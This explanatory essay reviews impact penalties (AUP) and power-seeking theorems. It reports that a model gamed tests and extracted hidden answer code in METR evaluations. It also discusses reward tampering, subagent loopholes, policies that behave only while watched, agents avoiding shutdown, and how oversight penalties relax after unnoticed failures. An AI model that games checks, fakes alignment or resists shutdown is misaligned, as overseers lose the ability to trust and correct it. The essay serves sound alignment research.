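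Turner's claim was about what training tends to produce, and he allowed for exceptions such as AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that maximises reward by definition. One critic added that even a training method with no planning in it can produce a network that plans, and that might pursue reward. Turner has also withdrawn one of his original arguments, that an agent early in training would know nothing about reward and so could not start to pursue it. This doesn't hold for language models, which are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

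### The penalty and its loopholes

The widget-making robot described earlier shows what changes for AUP. Suppose a training algorithm has the robot try each of its four actions equally often. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it earned more than the average, and less likely if it earned less. Standard algorithms such as PPO work roughly like this. With λ = 0.5, the differences from the average are:

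| Action | Primary reward only | With the AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Sharpen its cutting tool | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| Take over the next workshop | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Run its motor to ruin | +0.20 | +0.20 |

Training without the penalty strengthens the robot's tendency to take over more than any other behavior. Adding the penalty makes training slightly weaken that tendency, even if the robot has no information about the penalty.

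Suppose the robot could also build one of Armstrong's subagents, which would take over the workshop for it at no penalty and earn the full 1.2. A robot that understood its options and maximised AUP reward would build the subagent. But if the robot never builds one during training, the loophole has no effect on what it learns. The 2020 counterexamples describe the optimal policy for the AUP reward, and training may never produce a policy close to it.

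This is less reassuring for an agent that explores well. If the robot built the subagent even once, it would earn 0.7 more than the old average, and the algorithm would reinforce that action more strongly than any other. An agent can therefore learn to game a penalty without wanting reward, as long as it tries the loophole during training, whether by chance or because it thought of it.

The penalty may also fail to carry over to deployment. In SafeLife it was part of the training reward, and once training ended, the network chose its moves without computing any penalty. A robot trained not to take over the next workshop may have learned to avoid gaining power in general, but it may have learned only to stay out of that building, or even only to behave while people are watching. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes this last case, in which a policy with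 misaligned goals would act as people wish for as long as it expected to be penalised for doing otherwise. The high reward it earned would reinforce those goals, and after deployment it could seek power more openly.

The earlier proposals' guarantees weaken for the same reason. Turner's 2018 proof that his agent would never take an action over its penalty budget assumes that the agent compares each action with doing nothing, which a trained network might not do.

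### What current models do with a scoring rule

There is now good evidence that capable models find loopholes. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. They measure performance on tasks, so they are not evidence that the model was seeking power.

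Turner argues that behaviour like this does not contradict his essay, because finding an unintended way to pass a test is different from wanting the reward signal itself. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model in stages into tampering with its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. The distinction matters less for AUP, because a penalty that an agent can evade by an unintended route is a faulty scoring rule whatever the agent's motive.

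Making a penalty larger may not be enough either. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes experiments with scoring rules that include deductions, such as 100 points for a suspended account. The researchers multiplied the deductions by factors of up to 20 and tried other ways of restraining the models during training. They concluded that such measures narrow or slow the search for loopholes without fundamentally changing what the training optimises. However, their deductions were for particular outcomes, not for gains in ability.

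No one seems to have published a test of a penalty on power in a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. The closest is probably *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, whose penalty comes from overseers' scores rather than a measurement of power. It avoids one of the problems above because the penalty operates outside the agent. The agent proposes actions and rates each one, and a separate procedure subtracts the penalty from each rating and chooses an action. This works the same way whatever goals the agent picked up in training. In a test on coding problems, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the researchers had set against them.

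The procedure also adjusts the penalty strength after each action:

new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

Here the loss is 1 if the action turned out badly and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, λ rises by 0.95 after a bad outcome and falls by 0.05 after a good one. The long-run rate of bad outcomes then stays at or below about 5%, even in adversarial conditions. But a limit on the average is little help against a takeover, which only has to succeed once. The procedure also treats an unnoticed bad outcome as a good one and relaxes the penalty.

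### Power-seeking without optimal agents

The 2019 theorems were about optimal policies, and trained agents may not maximise their reward. In 2022, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, showed that similar results hold for many other ways of making decisions, so there may still be reason to expect trained agents to seek power.

Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. The player can be killed immediately by a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and death has the highest value in only two of them. An agent that picks the most valuable outcome therefore survives under four of the six, or two thirds. An agent that picks an outcome at random, without optimising anything, also survives two thirds of the time.

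The general result concerns any procedure that takes some setting θ and uses it to choose between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The setting could be a reward function or just a number. Turner and Tadepalli call the procedure retargetable from A to B if, whenever it favours A, rearranging the entries of θ in a particular way makes it favour B. Suppose n different rearrangements always do this, and no two of them ever lead to the same new setting. Then among all the rearranged versions of any θ,

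number favouring B ≥ n × number favouring A

In Pac-Man, n is 2, because the value of death can be swapped with the value of either the cherry or the apple. The theorem would not apply to a procedure that always chose death, because that procedure would not be retargetable.

The procedure can also be a whole training process that takes a reward function and produces a policy. The theorem avoids Turner's objection because it requires that the reward influence the policy, but the policy need not pursue reward. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an older learning algorithm, cannot learn to leave the first room under any of the reward functions they consider, so changing the reward does not retarget it. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. It would stay in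 the first room only if the key there were worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values would make it leave.

They speculate, but do not prove, that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones would produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions. They also note that the results do not show that anyone will build such an agent, and do not apply if training cannot be retargeted.

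The theorem is even weaker evidence about whether AUP would work. It counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, including many that no designer would choose. A penalised reward is one that a designer chose precisely because most others are dangerous. So the result is a reason to want something like AUP, but it doesn't show whether training on it would succeed.

### Goals that fit the training

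An agent's goal has to be consistent with how it learned to behave, so training does not pick at random from all possible goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training would have been optimal. The paper's example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end are both compatible with the training. If someone then puts the coin elsewhere, an agent with the second goal runs past it.

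Next, they place the agent in a new situation where one of its actions shuts it down. None of the states it could reach from there came up in training, so rearranging their rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 0.8, which the agent receives once. It could instead keep returning to a workbench with a reward of 0.3, and after discounting, all its visits are worth twice that reward. The workbench is worth 0.6 in total, so the agent accepts shutdown. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 0.3 and the workbench 1.6, so the agent avoids shutdown.

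A swap like this works for any place the agent can keep returning to, if the agent's discounted visits there add up to more than 1. With γ = 0.9, that includes any place the agent could reach within 22 moves and then stay in forever. If n places qualify, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% for nine places.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal, the goal is chosen at random from the compatible set, the sets of states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, and the new situation cuts the agent off from everything it saw in training. How they treat shutdown also matters. In the earlier examples of power, an agent that was switched off kept collecting the shutdown state's reward forever. Under that rule, with γ = 0.9, shutdown would still be worth 3 after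 the swap and the workbench only 1.6, so the agent would still accept shutdown.

The proof depends only on how the agent behaved in training, not on which reward produced that behaviour, so it also covers an agent trained with an AUP penalty. The penalty could help in a new situation if it made some of the goals compatible with the agent's training more likely than others. For example, an agent penalised for small gains in power might come to avoid large ones. The proof rules this out by assuming that the goal is chosen at random, so whether it would happen is a question for experiments. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly notes that the proof replaces an ideal of optimality with one of compatibility with training. The paper says that whether the most advanced trained models represent shutdown as a cost is an open question.

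### Thorstad's case against the theorems

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, doubts that any of these theorems show that agents would go as far as disempowering humanity. Many people consider the theorems' modelling tools too simple for human thought, and Thorstad finds it odd to apply them to agents clever enough to defeat humanity.

Thorstad's main complaint about counting goals is that it ignores the people who design the agent. Suppose someone can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the correct moral values among these options would favour something other than helping, but that doesn't show that a reasonably decent person is likely to harm her. Thorstad thinks the number of ways to disempower humanity is equally weak evidence of what an agent with some moral understanding would do.

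He also describes an environment called Dreamland, where an agent can enter one of two ordinary rooms or a large network of connected states. In the network, it does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the 2019 theorems imply that most reward functions favour counting sheep. If we reject this result because a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then we can't infer from the number of states that it would avoid shutdown either. If we accept the result, designers could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland.

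This is a larger version of the problem with the nine ways of being off, and it shows that the theorems depend on how we divide the world into states. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem has a related weakness, because it would classify an agent that leaves to count sheep forever as having avoided shutdown.

Their paper answers part of the complaint about designers by considering only goals that fit the training. But it treats all of those goals as equally likely in the new situation, so the complaint still applies there. Tarsney (2025) agrees that results resting on strong assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to the general claim. His own theorem covers only distributions of goals that favour no outcome in advance, but designers train an agent so that it will favour some outcomes. He does not try to defend the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically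 risky.

Thorstad's objections weaken the case for expecting a takeover by default, but they don't make AUP any more reliable. Designers may not need a penalty on power if they can shape an agent's goals well enough to answer the counting argument. Otherwise, they have little reason to trust that the agent will learn to follow the penalty.

### Turner's own assessment

Turner had doubts about using AUP on advanced systems well before he wrote his essay on reward. When he finished his series of posts in 2020, he wrote that he was not very excited about restraining advanced AI with impact measures. He worried that competition would lead someone to allow too much impact, partly because a penalty adds to the cost of training and developers would be tempted to cut corners. He also doubted that limiting any one agent would help if the danger came from many systems gradually taking the world in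 a bad direction.

Turner valued the research mainly for making people less confused. Without a formal account of power, one person might argue that AI will not try to take over the planet, because chimpanzees don't, and another that it will, because intelligent animals gather resources and survive. He thought both arguments were muddled, since animals do not follow optimal policies and evolution has narrowed the range of goals they have. With a theorem, people could instead discuss which distributions of goals are realistic. His later essay limits this benefit too, because a clear account of optimal policies does not describe what training produces.

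In 2021, Alex Turner told AXRP that he saw two uses for AUP. One was practical, such as keeping a robot from breaking things while it does its job. The other was to have a very powerful AI do something fairly good without changing the world too much, and he had become less hopeful about that. One reason was that AUP doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained agent to have the goal its developers intended. He considered this more pressing than choosing the right goal. He thought developers could probably specify a goal as simple as seeing red through a webcam forever, but the agent they trained for it might want something else. He also still doubted that any utility function would cleanly stop an agent from taking power.

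In his 2022 essay, he went further and advised researchers to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximise and to ask instead how training can produce good ways of thinking. This abandons the original purpose of the AUP formulas, though a designer could still use one as a training signal and test the resulting agent.

In the AXRP interview, Turner also discussed whether an AUP agent would let people correct it. He thought the penalty could help keep an off-switch working in some settings, but would not stop the agent from manipulating people, except where manipulation was a way to gain power. In 2018 he had considered a default policy in which the agent asks its engineers to inspect its plan and then waits for a month or two. If they disliked the plan, they would switch the agent off, so by default it would have very little power. He had since set such schemes aside, and said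 nobody should call a sufficiently capable AUP agent correctable. Yet he agreed that AUP depends on people being able to correct the agent, since otherwise it would keep pursuing a modest version of the wrong goal indefinitely.
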